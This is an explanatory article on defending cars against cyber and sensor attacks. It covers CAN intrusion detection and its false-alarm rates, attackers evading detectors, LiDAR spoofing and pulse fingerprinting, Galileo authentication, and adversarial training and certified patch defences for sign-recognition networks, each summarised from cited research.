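Wheel slip and sensor noise cause some disagreement in normal driving. If the detector raised an alarm at every large residual, a single bump could set it off, but a threshold high enough to ignore bumps would miss moderate errors that last. A cumulative sum avoids this problem. It starts at S_0 = 0 and follows the rule

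S_k = max(0, S_(k−1) + r_k − b), with an alarm when S_k > h.

The allowance b covers normal disagreement, and the threshold h sets how much excess error the detector tolerates in total.

Suppose the normal residual is 0.2 metres per second, with b = 0.5 and h = 5. A bump that causes one residual of 3 metres per second raises the sum to 2.5. The sum then falls by 0.3 at each normal check and returns to zero within a second, without an alarm. If an attacker makes the reported speed 1.5 metres per second too low, the sum rises by 1 at each check and passes 5 on the sixth check, after 0.6 seconds.

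An attacker who keeps the error at 0.4 metres per second never triggers the alarm, because the sum stays at zero. Such an error hardly matters for a single braking command, but if the localisation software relied on wheel speed alone, its position estimate would be off by 24 metres after a minute. A smaller b would catch this error but cause more false alarms.

The method can also miss an attacker who controls both the speed reading and the sensors used to predict it, because that attacker can make the two agree. Serag and colleagues describe several attempts to check data against other sensors or the car's current situation, and conclude that fully modelling the vehicle remains difficult because so many variables affect it. Physical checks therefore work best for a few quantities that several sensors measure, such as speed, and poorly for a door lock or a warning light.

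### Destroying a message in transit

On a CAN bus, a detector that flags a message quickly enough can also block it by overwriting it with 0s, so that the receivers discard it. The sender's hardware automatically resends the message, and the detector overwrites each attempt until CAN's error rules remove the sender from the bus after 32 failures in a row.

*CAN Networks Security in Smart Grids Communication Technologies* (2025) demonstrates this on a slow bus that carries 10,000 bits a second, so each bit lasts 100 microseconds. The detector must interrupt the message before the acknowledgement near its end. Cars commonly run CAN at 500,000 bits a second, so each bit lasts 2 microseconds. At that speed, a detector that needs the complete data must decide during the 15-bit checksum that follows, which lasts about 30 microseconds.

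That may be enough for a simple rule or fast dedicated hardware, but not for most neural networks. For example, *Phantom of the Masquerade* (Ameen, Moriano and Ahmed, 2026) describes a fairly simple network that takes 2.3 to 5.9 milliseconds to process each group of messages, so a message arrives well before the network has finished checking it.

False alarms also do more damage when the detector destroys messages. A false alarm about a brake message deletes it, and 32 in a row would stop the brake ECU from sending messages. Serag and colleagues therefore combine message destruction with detection methods that have very few false positives, such as a central monitor that checks authentication tags.

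### 720 false alarms an hour

Suppose a CAN bus carries 2,000 messages a second and the detector judges each one separately, with a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent. In an hour of normal driving it raises

2,000 × 3,600 × 0.0001 = 720 false alarms,

or one every five seconds.

Attacks are rare, so false alarms also greatly outnumber correct ones. If one hour of driving in a thousand includes an attack with 1,000 forged messages, and the detector catches 99 per cent of them, it raises 990 correct alarms in those thousand hours and about 720,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 730 is correct. Most cars would be attacked far less often than this.

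Designers can wait for several suspicious messages in a row before raising an alarm, though this delays the alarm. If errors were independent, requiring two in a row would cut false alarms to 0.072 an hour, or one every 14 hours. But a pothole or a cold morning affects many consecutive messages, so errors tend to cluster and the real improvement is smaller.

High accuracy on a balanced dataset does not show how many of a detector's alarms will be false on the road. A detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal messages scores 99 per cent on a dataset that is half attacks. In a car where one message in a million is forged, it is still 99 per cent accurate, compared with 99.9999 per cent for a detector that never raises an alarm, but only about one in 10,000 of its alarms is real.

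F1 can mislead too. In *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026) report an F1 of 80 per cent for one detector on recordings from a Kia Soul. Its Matthews correlation coefficient was zero, on a scale where random guessing scores zero and perfect detection scores 100 per cent. If two thirds of the samples contained attacks, a detector could get the same F1 by flagging every sample.

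They excluded another, widely cited method after finding that the correctly detected attacks and the correctly accepted normal messages seemed to be swapped in its published table. The swap had inflated the method's scores, and its authors confirmed the inconsistency.

### Other cars and other attacks

The most popular collection of CAN recordings, the Car-Hacking dataset, is easy for detectors. Hegde and colleagues found that a trivial rule that looks for unknown or dominant identifiers and for bytes that never change exceeds an F1 of 0.99 on every attack in it. Koltai and colleagues also note that the car was stationary during the attacks but moving during the normal recordings, so a detector could score well by recognising a parked car.

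Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing the Lack of Comparability & Testing in CAN Intrusion Detection Research*, complained that attacks in the available data were usually too easy to detect. They published the ROAD dataset, which has more than 3.5 hours of traffic from one vehicle on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn in place. Its attacks include masquerades that reuse genuine identifiers. ROAD is a harder test, but it contains only about three hours of normal traffic, so a detector that raised no false alarms in that time could still average one an hour over a longer period.

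Ameen and colleagues tested their neural network on five masquerade attacks from ROAD. The training and test data came from the same car, but they divided the recordings by time before cutting them into overlapping groups of messages, so that no message appeared in both sets. For each attack, they report the probability that a randomly chosen attack sample gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. This probability ranged from 0.831 to 0.999, where 0.5 is chance. The network did worst on attacks that changed a single bit or used a rarely sent message.

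Koltai and colleagues compared five detectors on seven datasets, apparently retraining each detector on normal traffic from every dataset. The table gives the best and worst correlation coefficient for each.

| Detector | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Links between message values | 98% (Hyundai Sonata) | 0% (Kia Soul) |
| Order of identifiers | 99.6% (Volvo V40) | 0% (Kia Soul) |
| Message statistics | 96% (Hyundai Sonata) | 10% (Volvo V40) |
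| Neural network CANet | 86% (synthetic data) | 17% (ROAD) |
| Neural network CANShield | 84% (synthetic data) | 12% (CrySyS, a real car) |

The Kia recordings have known labelling problems, so the zeros may exaggerate the fall. But in another dataset, with identical attacks on two cars, the detector that uses links between message values reached an F1 of 89 per cent on a Renault Clio and 30 per cent on an Opel Astra, so differences between attacks can't explain that gap. These scores are probably optimistic because, for detectors that produce an anomaly score, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1.

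Detection depended as much on the type of attack as on the car. Averaged across datasets, the best of three detectors reached an F1 of 94 per cent against flooding, but only 51 per cent against replays and 14 per cent against attacks that silence an ECU.

These tests are easier than running a detector on a new car without retraining it. *can-train-and-test* (2023), a dataset of 193 million lines by Brooke Lampe and Weizhi Meng, separates the difficulty of an unfamiliar vehicle from that of an unfamiliar attack. It tests a detector on known and unknown vehicles, each with known and unknown attacks.

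Hegde and colleagues studied the same questions with other recordings and got poor results. They set a threshold meant to allow 1 per cent false positives, but when they moved the detector to other vehicle datasets without adjusting it, it flagged all normal traffic as an attack. Results depended heavily on how many identifiers the vehicles shared. Between the Hyundai Sonata and a Kia Soul, which have 22 in common, the detector still caught 94 to 98 per cent of attacks, but it also flagged 25 to 47 per cent of normal samples. Recalibration on the new vehicle brought F1 back to between 0.66 and 0.88, except on one dataset, where it reached only 0.15.

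Detectors can also miss unknown attacks. One caught 99.9 per cent of forged engine-speed messages but, without retraining, none of the forged gear messages. This is odd for a method that learns only from normal traffic, and it suggests that the detector had learned peculiarities of each recording.

New attacks are a bigger problem for a manufacturer than unfamiliar cars. It can record normal traffic from each model and recalibrate after updates that change the messages, but it has no recordings of attacks that nobody has invented yet. Koltai and colleagues therefore recommend combining several lightweight detectors with different strengths. This should catch more types of attack, but it also produces more false alarms if any one detector can trigger an alert.

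### Attackers who adapt to the detector

In all these tests, the attacker did not try to avoid detection. Longari and colleagues tested attackers who alter their forged messages to do so. They used the Car-Hacking data and recordings from an Alfa Romeo Giulia with simulated attacks. They assumed the attacker already controls a device on the bus and can remove genuine messages.

They compared attackers with three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker has a complete copy of the detector and its training data. A grey-box attacker has only the training data, and a black-box attacker has only recordings from a similar car. An attacker without a copy of the detector trains a substitute, finds messages that pass it, and relies on those messages passing the real detector too. In each case, an algorithm changes the forged values step by step in the direction that lowers the anomaly score.

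The table shows the share of malicious messages that each detector caught, averaged over all attacks and all three evasion algorithms. The averages for unaltered attacks are calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| Detector | Unaltered attack | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message network | 55% | 35% | 52% | 51% |
| CANdito | 76% | 71% | 72% | 73% |
| Short LSTM | 71% | 47% | 64% | 64% |
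| Long LSTM | 69% | 45% | 62% | 62% |
| Short GRU | 71% | 49% | 64% | 64% |
| Long GRU | 71% | 48% | 64% | 64% |

The LSTM and GRU detectors predict the next message from the 39 before it, while CANdito reconstructs 40 messages together. CANdito resisted attack best, partly because it gives less weight to the latest message. Knowing the exact detector helped the attacker far more than having the training data, which is a reason to keep the detector's parameters secret and vary them between models.

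These averages include weak evasion algorithms, so a capable attacker would do better. The most effective algorithm lowered detection by 31 percentage points on average when the attacker had white-box knowledge and by about 10 points otherwise. In the worst white-box cases on the Alfa Romeo data, detection fell by 60 points.

Several conditions limited the attacker:

- Evasion often undid the attack. The altered values sometimes came so close to the genuine ones that the car would have behaved almost normally, which is as good as detection from a safety point of view.
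- Calculating the alterations takes too long on a live bus. When the researchers prepared sequences in advance, these worked reliably for only 2 of 12 identifiers, both with slowly changing values. For the others, the traffic just before the attack had to match the original recording almost exactly.
- Without knowledge of the detector, some alterations made the attack easier to detect.

The tests used recorded traffic, so they don't show how a real car would react to the forged messages or how its reaction would change later traffic. They also overstate the need for evasion. Even the best detector missed most of the replayed messages, so an attacker who can achieve their goal by replaying recorded messages has little need to alter them.

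Training a detector on altered attacks can help. In an earlier experiment that Longari and colleagues cite, evasion cut the detection rate on an in-vehicle Ethernet network from 98 to 2 per cent, and retraining brought it back to almost 98 per cent. They warn that retraining could increase false alarms on CAN, perhaps enough to make the detector unusable.

### Monitoring a whole fleet

UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles after sale. To do this, a manufacturer can have its cars send alarms to a central team, often called a vehicle security operations centre. The team can also examine server logs, which helps because some attacks leave no trace on the CAN bus. In an attack like the one on Kia's dealer website, the cars receive only authentic commands, but the team could notice from the logs that one dealer account was claiming many unrelated cars.

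Comparing cars also helps explain an alarm. If thousands of cars raise the same alarm within an hour of installing an update, the update has probably changed their normal traffic. If the alarm spreads among cars that have had no update, an attack is more likely.

False alarms limit this work too. Suppose each car filters its own alarms well enough to send only one false report a month. A fleet of 10,000 cars would still send about 333 a day. At 15 minutes each, investigating them would take 83 hours, a full day's work for ten analysts. A manufacturer with a million cars would need about a thousand analysts, so in practice software has to group the reports, and analysts could then easily miss an attack on a single car.

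The benchmarks above all use recordings from individual cars, so they don't show how many attacks such a centre would find. The centre would also be too slow to stop a forged braking command. It is most useful against attacks that spread, because an alarm from the first few cars may give the manufacturer time to block a server account or close a port before the attacker reaches the rest.

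## Can sensors be made to reject false signals?

Cryptography and intrusion detection check messages that a computer has already written, but the light and radio waves that reach a sensor carry no certificate or authentication tag. A sensor that emits its own pulses can, however, mark them and accept only echoes with the same mark. LiDAR makers have developed this idea the most.

In the usual automotive LiDAR, if the echo of a pulse arrives after a time t, the distance to the object is

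d = ct / 2,

where c is the speed of light. The division by two is there because the light travels out and back. An echo from a pedestrian 40 metres away takes 267 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). If a stronger pulse of the same wavelength reaches the detector 100 nanoseconds earlier, the LiDAR records a point at 25 metres instead. The basic design measures only when light arrives and how strong it is, so any light in the receiving window counts as an echo.

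An attacker with a laser can add false points to a lidar's data to form an object that doesn't exist, which may make the car brake unnecessarily. False points can also replace the points on a real object, so that the car fails to detect it.

### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

Early automotive LiDARs fired on a fixed schedule, so an attacker who knew the schedule could arrange false points into a chosen shape. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) studied nine LiDARs and injected more than 6,000 false points into an older one, whereas a real car close ahead produces about 2,000 points.

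Many newer LiDARs fire each pulse at a slightly random moment. Manufacturers added this feature to keep the LiDARs of neighbouring cars from interfering with one another, but it also prevents an attacker from predicting exactly when each pulse will fire. False pulses still register, but at random distances. Researchers measured injection on seven LiDARs, and only one, a 2016 model, let them precisely control the injected shape.

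However, random distances are enough to make an object disappear. If an attacker floods the detector with pulses, most of the points on a pedestrian move somewhere else, whatever the LiDAR's timing. The team simulated this attack on a car driving at 40 km/h with Baidu's Apollo software. When the flood began at least 18 metres from a stationary car, the simulated vehicle hit the stationary car in all ten trials, even with randomised timing.

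Some commercial LiDARs also use a pulse fingerprint. They fire two pulses for each measurement, with a random gap between them, and accept only a pair of echoes with the same gap. In the same simulation, a car with such a LiDAR never hit the obstacle.

Fingerprinting worked less well against fake objects, because about 100 false points still got through and some object detectors need only 10 to report a car. With the attacker limited to about 100 points, fake cars fooled a detector trained on the public nuScenes dataset 92 per cent of the time, but Apollo's detector only 5 per cent. The detectors that best resisted fake cars were also among the easiest to make miss real ones, so switching detectors to prevent one attack can make the other easier.

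A flood of pulses can also match the fingerprint by accident. If the receiver tolerates an error of τ in the gap and the false pulses arrive a time T apart, the chance of a match is ideally

min(1, τ / T).

A fast enough flood of laser pulses therefore always matches the fingerprint. In practice, a laser firing at such rates overheats and loses power, which protected the fingerprint. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues got round this limit with an attack that adapts to the LiDAR's scan (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*). In stationary tests, it removed at least 96 per cent of the points in a limited field of view from two commercial LiDARs with fingerprinting.

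They then tested a car driving at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. On a LiDAR without fingerprinting, the simpler flood hid the pedestrian at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance at 60 km/h. The table gives the results for a fingerprinted LiDAR under the adaptive attack at the same speed.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Attack success rate | Pedestrian detected without an attack |
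|---|---|---|
| 20–30 m | 50% | 49% |
| 30–40 m | 87% | 53% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 70% |
| 50–70 m | 100% | 100% |

Beyond 50 metres, the software always detected the pedestrian without the attack and never with it, so the fingerprint clearly failed at that distance. At 20 to 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time even without the attack, so the 50 per cent figure there is no evidence that the attack worked. The test therefore does not show how much the fingerprint helps just before the car must brake.

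In a separate experiment, a small vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware drove into an inflatable car at 5 km/h. Its LiDAR was an older model with neither random timing nor a fingerprint.

More pulses would make a fingerprint harder to match, but eye-safety rules cap the laser's power. If a LiDAR fires N pulses for each measurement, each can have only 1/N of the power, and the range falls by a factor of roughly √N. A LiDAR that reaches 200 metres with one pulse would reach about 141 metres with two and 100 with four.

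### The Keio chip

A chip from Keio University in Japan, published in October 2026, keeps to two pulses and varies their strength as well as the gap. Several of its designers had also worked on the attacks. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, describe how the LiDAR picks a random gap g_k and a random amplitude ratio r_k for each shot k. The ratio is the strength of the first pulse divided by that of the second. The receiver measures the gap g and the ratio r of each pair of echoes, and accepts the pair only if

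|g − g_k| ≤ τ and |r − r_k| ≤ ε,

where τ and ε are the tolerances.

Suppose a sensor sends two light pulses 300 nanoseconds apart, with strengths in a ratio of 5 to 3. A dark coat reflects little light, but it weakens both pulses equally, so their ratio is still 5 to 3. A flood of equally strong false pulses may well contain two that are 300 nanoseconds apart, but their ratio is 1 to 1, so the receiver rejects them. The comparison fails if the light is strong enough to saturate the receiver, because the measured strengths are then no longer proportional to the real ones.

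Measuring the strength of every pulse would normally take a converter that runs all the time, although useful pulses arrive less than 1 per cent of the time. The Keio chip starts its converter only when a pulse arrives and takes three samples around the peak, which cuts the converter's power use by 99 per cent. Samples one nanosecond apart would normally limit the distance resolution to 15 centimetres, but the chip improves the resolution to 1 centimetre by fitting a parabola through the three samples. The prototype has a range of 120 metres for bright surfaces and 50 metres for dark ones, which the team attributes to losses in its optics.

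The researchers tested the fingerprint with a pedestrian 40 metres away. Without an attack, every measurement succeeded. Under attack, every measurement failed without the fingerprint, but 73 per cent succeeded with it and the pedestrian reappeared in the point cloud.

The researchers scanned the scene twice under attack, with the laser at two power levels, and applied the amplitude check afterwards to the recorded data rather than on the chip. They have not yet shown the chip generating and checking random pairs in real time, and they tested only indoors.

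The tests also used only the original flood, which existing fingerprints resist fairly well, not the adaptive attack that defeats them. The 73 per cent therefore measures the improvement over a LiDAR with no fingerprint. An advantage over current products is plausible but unproven. If a flood were fast enough to match every gap, only the amplitude ratio would protect the LiDAR, and that protection would depend heavily on how finely the receiver can distinguish ratios.

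Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that relayed pulses would need a further defence, because an attacker who captures the LiDAR's own pulses and sends them back preserves both the gap and the ratio. However, a relay can't make an object appear closer than the relay device or in a different direction from it.

Mirrors cause a similar problem because they redirect the LiDAR's own light, which still carries the fingerprint. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) proposes classifying each echo by its intensity and pulse width, since a mirror returns an unusually clean pulse. This would first need large datasets labelled by material. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) investigates manipulating a LiDAR with electromagnetic interference instead of light. Interference that entered the electronics after the fingerprint check would bypass it.

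A type of LiDAR called FMCW compares the returning light with its own laser's wave, which gives it some resistance to other lasers. Its higher cost has limited its use in cars.

### Checking the finished point cloud

Software can also look for signs of an attack after the LiDAR has produced its points. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, assumed that an attacker could inject at most 200 points, a tenth of what a real car nearby would return. With so few points, the laser would still reach the road behind most of the fake car, whereas a solid car would block it. Their occlusion check, CARLO, looks for detected cars that the laser has passed through. It cut the average success rate of fake cars from about 80 per cent to 5.5 per cent, and a detector redesigned to learn the same rule cut it to 2.3 per cent.

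A related check looks for the empty "shadow" that a solid object leaves behind it in the point cloud. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) gives its detection rate as 94 per cent. The paper's own method uses 20 earlier scans to predict where objects should be. It caught more than 98 per cent of fake cars that suddenly appeared eight metres ahead, since these had no history in the earlier scans. It caught only 47 to 57 per cent of fake pedestrians, probably because the prediction model recognises small objects poorly. Each fake lasted for a single scan, and the method might miss one that persisted long enough to appear in the earlier scans too.

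Attackers are no longer limited to the 200 false points once assumed. Sato and colleagues injected 6,000, enough to fill in the shape of a whole car, which makes the fake much harder to detect with occlusion and shadow checks. They did this only on the LiDAR with predictable timing, so the checks may still be useful on newer models, where false points scatter.

Software can at least raise an alarm when a flood of random points hides objects. Sato and colleagues argued in 2025 that the random pattern should be easy to recognise. But an alarm doesn't locate the hidden objects. In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) ran two standard noise filters on flooded point clouds. The filters removed some of the noise but restored no objects, because the points that had shown those objects were gone.

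The team found the missing objects in data that a LiDAR normally discards. For each measurement, the detector records how the light rises and falls over time. The LiDAR keeps only the strongest peak in this waveform. During a flood, the strongest peak is usually false, but the real echo is often still in the waveform.

Many LiDARs fire several beams at once, which helps to distinguish false pulses from real echoes. The attacker's beam is wide enough to hit all the receivers, so the false pulses appear at the same moments in every waveform, while real echoes return at different times from objects at different distances. A neural network, PULSAR-Net, deletes the pulses it classifies as false, and the LiDAR then uses the strongest remaining peak. In simulated attacks on these LiDARs, this recovered 82 to 90 per cent of the points. Subtracting the average waveform, a much simpler method, recovered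 less than half.

With a specially built LiDAR that outputs its waveforms, the method recovered 92 per cent of hidden vehicles in stationary tests and 73 per cent while driving at up to 30.5 km/h. The driving tests included no attack-free recordings, so the software might have missed some of the remaining vehicles even without an attack. The network processes about 32 scans a second on a high-end graphics card, which is fast enough but adds to the car's computing load. Most commercial LiDARs do not give access to their waveforms, so a manufacturer could not add this defence through a software update alone.

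### A false position

False LiDAR points can also make a car miscalculate its location. Many vehicles estimate their movement by aligning each LiDAR scan with earlier ones, a technique called LiDAR SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). If enough false points move together, the software can mistake their movement for the car's.

In simulations, false signals misled cars about their position even on streets with many walls and corners, where engineers had thought this would be difficult. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), an older attack caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 22.8 per cent of trials, and a new one with moving false points did so in 87.2 per cent. Much smaller errors also matter. The paper cites an earlier estimate that an error of 0.29 metres can take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road.

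Their defence compares the LiDAR's estimate with dead reckoning, which calculates the car's movement from inertial sensors and wheel rotation. A laser can't affect either. The system computes

D = w₁ × E_orientation + w₂ × E_speed,

where the two errors measure how far the estimates disagree about direction and speed, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. When D exceeds a threshold, the car discards the LiDAR position and continues on dead reckoning. After the attack it restarts the LiDAR software and joins the new path to the old one.

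In two simulated validation runs, 96 per cent of the detector's alarms were correct (its precision), and it caught 97 per cent of what it should have (its recall). As with intrusion detection, the precision would be lower on real roads, where attacks are rare. Nagata and colleagues tested the attack indoors on a real, older LiDAR, but they did not test the defence on real equipment. They also found it difficult to choose the best weights for a route not known in advance.

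Dead reckoning can replace the LiDAR only briefly. If the estimated heading is off by half a degree, a car at 50 km/h drifts sideways by 12 centimetres a second and exceeds the 0.29 metres in less than three seconds, unless another sensor keeps it in its lane. An attacker who shifts the position slowly enough may also stay below the threshold. LiDARs with random timing protect better, because the attack depends on knowing the scan pattern.

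### Satellite navigation

Satellite navigation signals, unlike echoes, come from a sender that a receiver can authenticate. Europe's Galileo system has offered this to the public since July 2025 through Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Each satellite broadcasts its orbit and clock data with a short authentication tag, then releases the key for that tag about 30 seconds later. By the time an attacker learns the key, receivers no longer accept new tags made with it. The receiver must know the approximate time for this to work.

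OSNMA's keys form a hash chain like the one Cena and colleagues propose for in-vehicle networks. An elliptic-curve signature authenticates the start of the chain, so OSNMA depends on the same mathematics as V2X signatures. Civilian GPS signals have no comparable authentication in regular service.

OSNMA proves that the data came from Galileo, but a receiver works out its position from when the signals arrive. A signal that arrives one microsecond late makes the satellite seem 300 metres further away. An attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them without changing the data, so every authentication tag remains valid. If all the signals have the same extra delay, the receiver calculates the position of the attacker's recording antenna instead of its own.

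The delay also makes the receiver's clock appear to jump, which a receiver that has tracked the signals continuously can detect. After a minute in a tunnel, however, a clock with an uncertainty of one part in ten million could be wrong by 6 microseconds, enough to conceal a delay equivalent to 1.8 kilometres. Comparing the position with dead reckoning can still reveal a sudden change, though again not a slow one. Galileo also plans to authenticate the ranging codes that receivers use to time the signals. This should make signals harder to forge, but a complete recording would still contain the genuine codes.

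### Radar and cameras

In ordinary production cars, neither radar nor cameras have protection comparable to LiDAR fingerprints or OSNMA. Radar could in principle get it, because it emits its own radio waves and can vary them from one measurement to the next. Some radars already do this, but like the first random-timing LiDARs, they do it to avoid interference, which is a less demanding goal than resisting an attacker who studies the signal and sends back a false one.

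A camera emits no pulses that could be marked to help it reject false signals. Software can detect when a laser has blinded the camera because part of the picture turns white, but a projected image gives no such sign.

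## Can driving models be hardened against adversarial inputs?

A camera records a projected pedestrian or a taped stop sign just as they appear, so any defence has to come from the neural network that interprets the image. Engineers can train the network on altered images. They can also wrap it in a procedure that provably gives the right answer whatever an attacker puts on a small part of the image. Both approaches have worked to some degree in the laboratory, mostly on image classifiers. There is much less evidence that they work on the newest driving models, which turn camera images directly into a path or a written decision.

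### Training on altered images

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, written θ, to make its average error on a set of labelled images small. Adversarial training makes the error small on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce within a set limit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, give the usual formula:

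min over θ of (1/N) × Σ [ max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of L(y_i, f_θ(x_i + δ_i)) ].

Here x_i is one of N images, y_i is its correct label, and δ_i is the attacker's change to the pixels, limited to size ε. The loss L grows as the network f_θ's answer gets worse. The inner maximum represents the attacker, and the outer minimum represents the defender.

For a network that classifies traffic signs, one round of training runs as follows:

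1. Take a batch of sign images with their correct labels and add a tiny random change to each.
2. Calculate, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and trim any change larger than ε. If ε is 8/255, no pixel can move by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often about ten times.
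5. Adjust the weights once to lower the loss on the altered images.

Each repetition takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten repetitions takes roughly eleven times as much computation. *NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the method impractical for large driving models because it requires so much computation and lowers accuracy on normal images.

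Accuracy falls because the network must give the same answer for every permitted change, so it has to ignore fine details that an attacker could fake, even if they help on normal images. In the 2018 experiments that made the method standard, Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a network to recognise ten kinds of object in small photographs. Hardening raised its accuracy under attack from 3.5 to 45.8 per cent but lowered its accuracy on normal photographs from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. At those rates, the hardened network makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers have altered more than about 16 per cent of the images. A mistake that an attacker chooses may do more harm than a random one, which would justify hardening at a lower rate of attack. Larger networks and more training data have since narrowed the gap but have not closed it.

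The network also learns to resist only the kind of change it was trained on. A sticker alters few pixels but can alter them completely, so training on faint changes across the whole image may not help much. Trainers can instead use the inner step to choose the contents of a patch. *PBCAT* (2025) applies patch-based training to object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. *IPG* (2025) notes that this remains difficult because a patch can appear anywhere.

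End-to-end driving models raise a further problem because they combine perception, prediction and planning in one network, and each stage has its own loss. Zhang, Wang and their team say they were the first to apply adversarial training to such models. They altered the camera image and the input to each stage, choosing all the changes to raise the total loss. Their method did 5 to 10 percentage points better than other forms of adversarial training. However, the strongest attacker in their tests could alter the data passing between stages, which an attacker limited to stickers could not do, and the changes were small alterations rather than patches.

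### A guarantee within a radius

Adversarial training proves nothing about attacks stronger than those used in training. Randomised smoothing does give a proof. It classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that this answer stays the same for every change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

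The noise has standard deviation σ, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The most common answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

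A sticker that changes 300 pixel values by 0.5 each has size √(300 × 0.5²) = 8.7, more than 13 times the radius, so the guarantee does not cover it. The guarantee would cover a change of 0.5 to one pixel value, but not to two. It would also cover a faint change of about 3 brightness levels to every pixel of a 32-by-32 colour image.

To reach 8.7 with the same probabilities, σ would have to increase to about 6.8. Noise that large, nearly seven times the difference between black and white, would make the sign unrecognizable. Smoothing is therefore suited to defending against faint changes to the whole picture, not against tape on a sign.

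### Covering the patch

Defences against patches assume that the attacker may change pixels by any amount, but only in one small area. PatchCleanser (2022) uses black masks to cover that area without having to find it first. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies PatchCleanser to German road signs.

Their larger network processes images 128 pixels wide, and the patch may be up to 20 pixels wide, or 2.4 per cent of the image. On a real sign 75 centimetres across, that is a sticker roughly 12 centimetres wide. The defence uses 36 overlapping masks, each 38 pixels wide, arranged so that at least one covers the patch completely wherever it is. It then works as follows:

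1. Classify the image 36 times, each time with a different mask. If all the answers agree, accept them.
2. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority answer and add every other mask to it in turn. If the answer never changes, accept it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, accept the majority answer.

Suppose tape on a stop sign makes the network classify it as a speed limit sign. If the network can recognise the clean sign with any two masks on it, it outputs "stop" whenever a mask hides the tape, with or without a second mask. A mask that misses the tape may produce "speed limit", but adding the mask that hides the tape changes the output to "stop". The false answer therefore fails step 2, while the correct one either passes it or already has the majority.

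To certify an image, engineers check the clean version with each of the 36 masks and every pair of them, which takes 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 predictions. If all are correct, no single patch of the permitted size can change the result, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

Traffic signs are hard to certify because their meaning often depends on a small symbol in the middle. Speed-limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same with the digits covered. A smaller network's error rate was about 3 per cent with a mask at the edge, but 50 to 59 per cent with the four masks over the centre, and the defence could not certify any of 651 speed-limit images. Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the networks on masked signs, with extra masks near the centre. The table gives the larger network's accuracy on 2,000 test images.

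| Test | Normal training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean signs, no defence | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Clean signs, with defence | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Signs with a patch, no defence | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Signs with a patch, with defence | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| Certified against any patch of that size | 4.8% | 60.0% |

With normal training, the defence slightly lowered accuracy under attack because the network made many mistakes on masked signs. Training with masks fixed this but lowered accuracy on clean signs by 2.4 percentage points. The test attack targeted the undefended network, so an attacker who designed patches to defeat the masking might push accuracy below 85.7 per cent, but could not push it below 60.0 per cent on these images without a larger patch or a second one. All the patches were digital, so the test did not cover the effects of printing or changing light.

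Running time depends on the number of masks. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports between 4 and 155 milliseconds per image for a related defence. Using fewer masks is faster, but each one has to be larger. With nine masks instead of 36, the number of predictions needed for a certificate would fall from 666 to 45, but each mask would hide 19 per cent of the sign instead of 9.

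These results apply to signs already cropped from the camera image. A car must first detect the sign, and running a detector many times on a full image is slow. If one run takes 20 milliseconds, 36 runs take 0.72 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 10 metres. All 666 runs would take 13 seconds. ObjectSeeker, a 2023 method listed in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), adapts masking to detectors, but it certifies them only against patches that hide objects, not against patches that create false ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) adds that certified defences depend on a patch size and number fixed in advance, and an attacker may not keep to those limits.

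### Stickers tested on cars

Attacks that work well on research models often fail on cars already on sale. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. Each car had a driver-assistance function that displays stop signs, speed limits or both. The researchers reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign. They did not know the cars' software, so they designed each attack on two public detectors and relied on it to work on the cars too.

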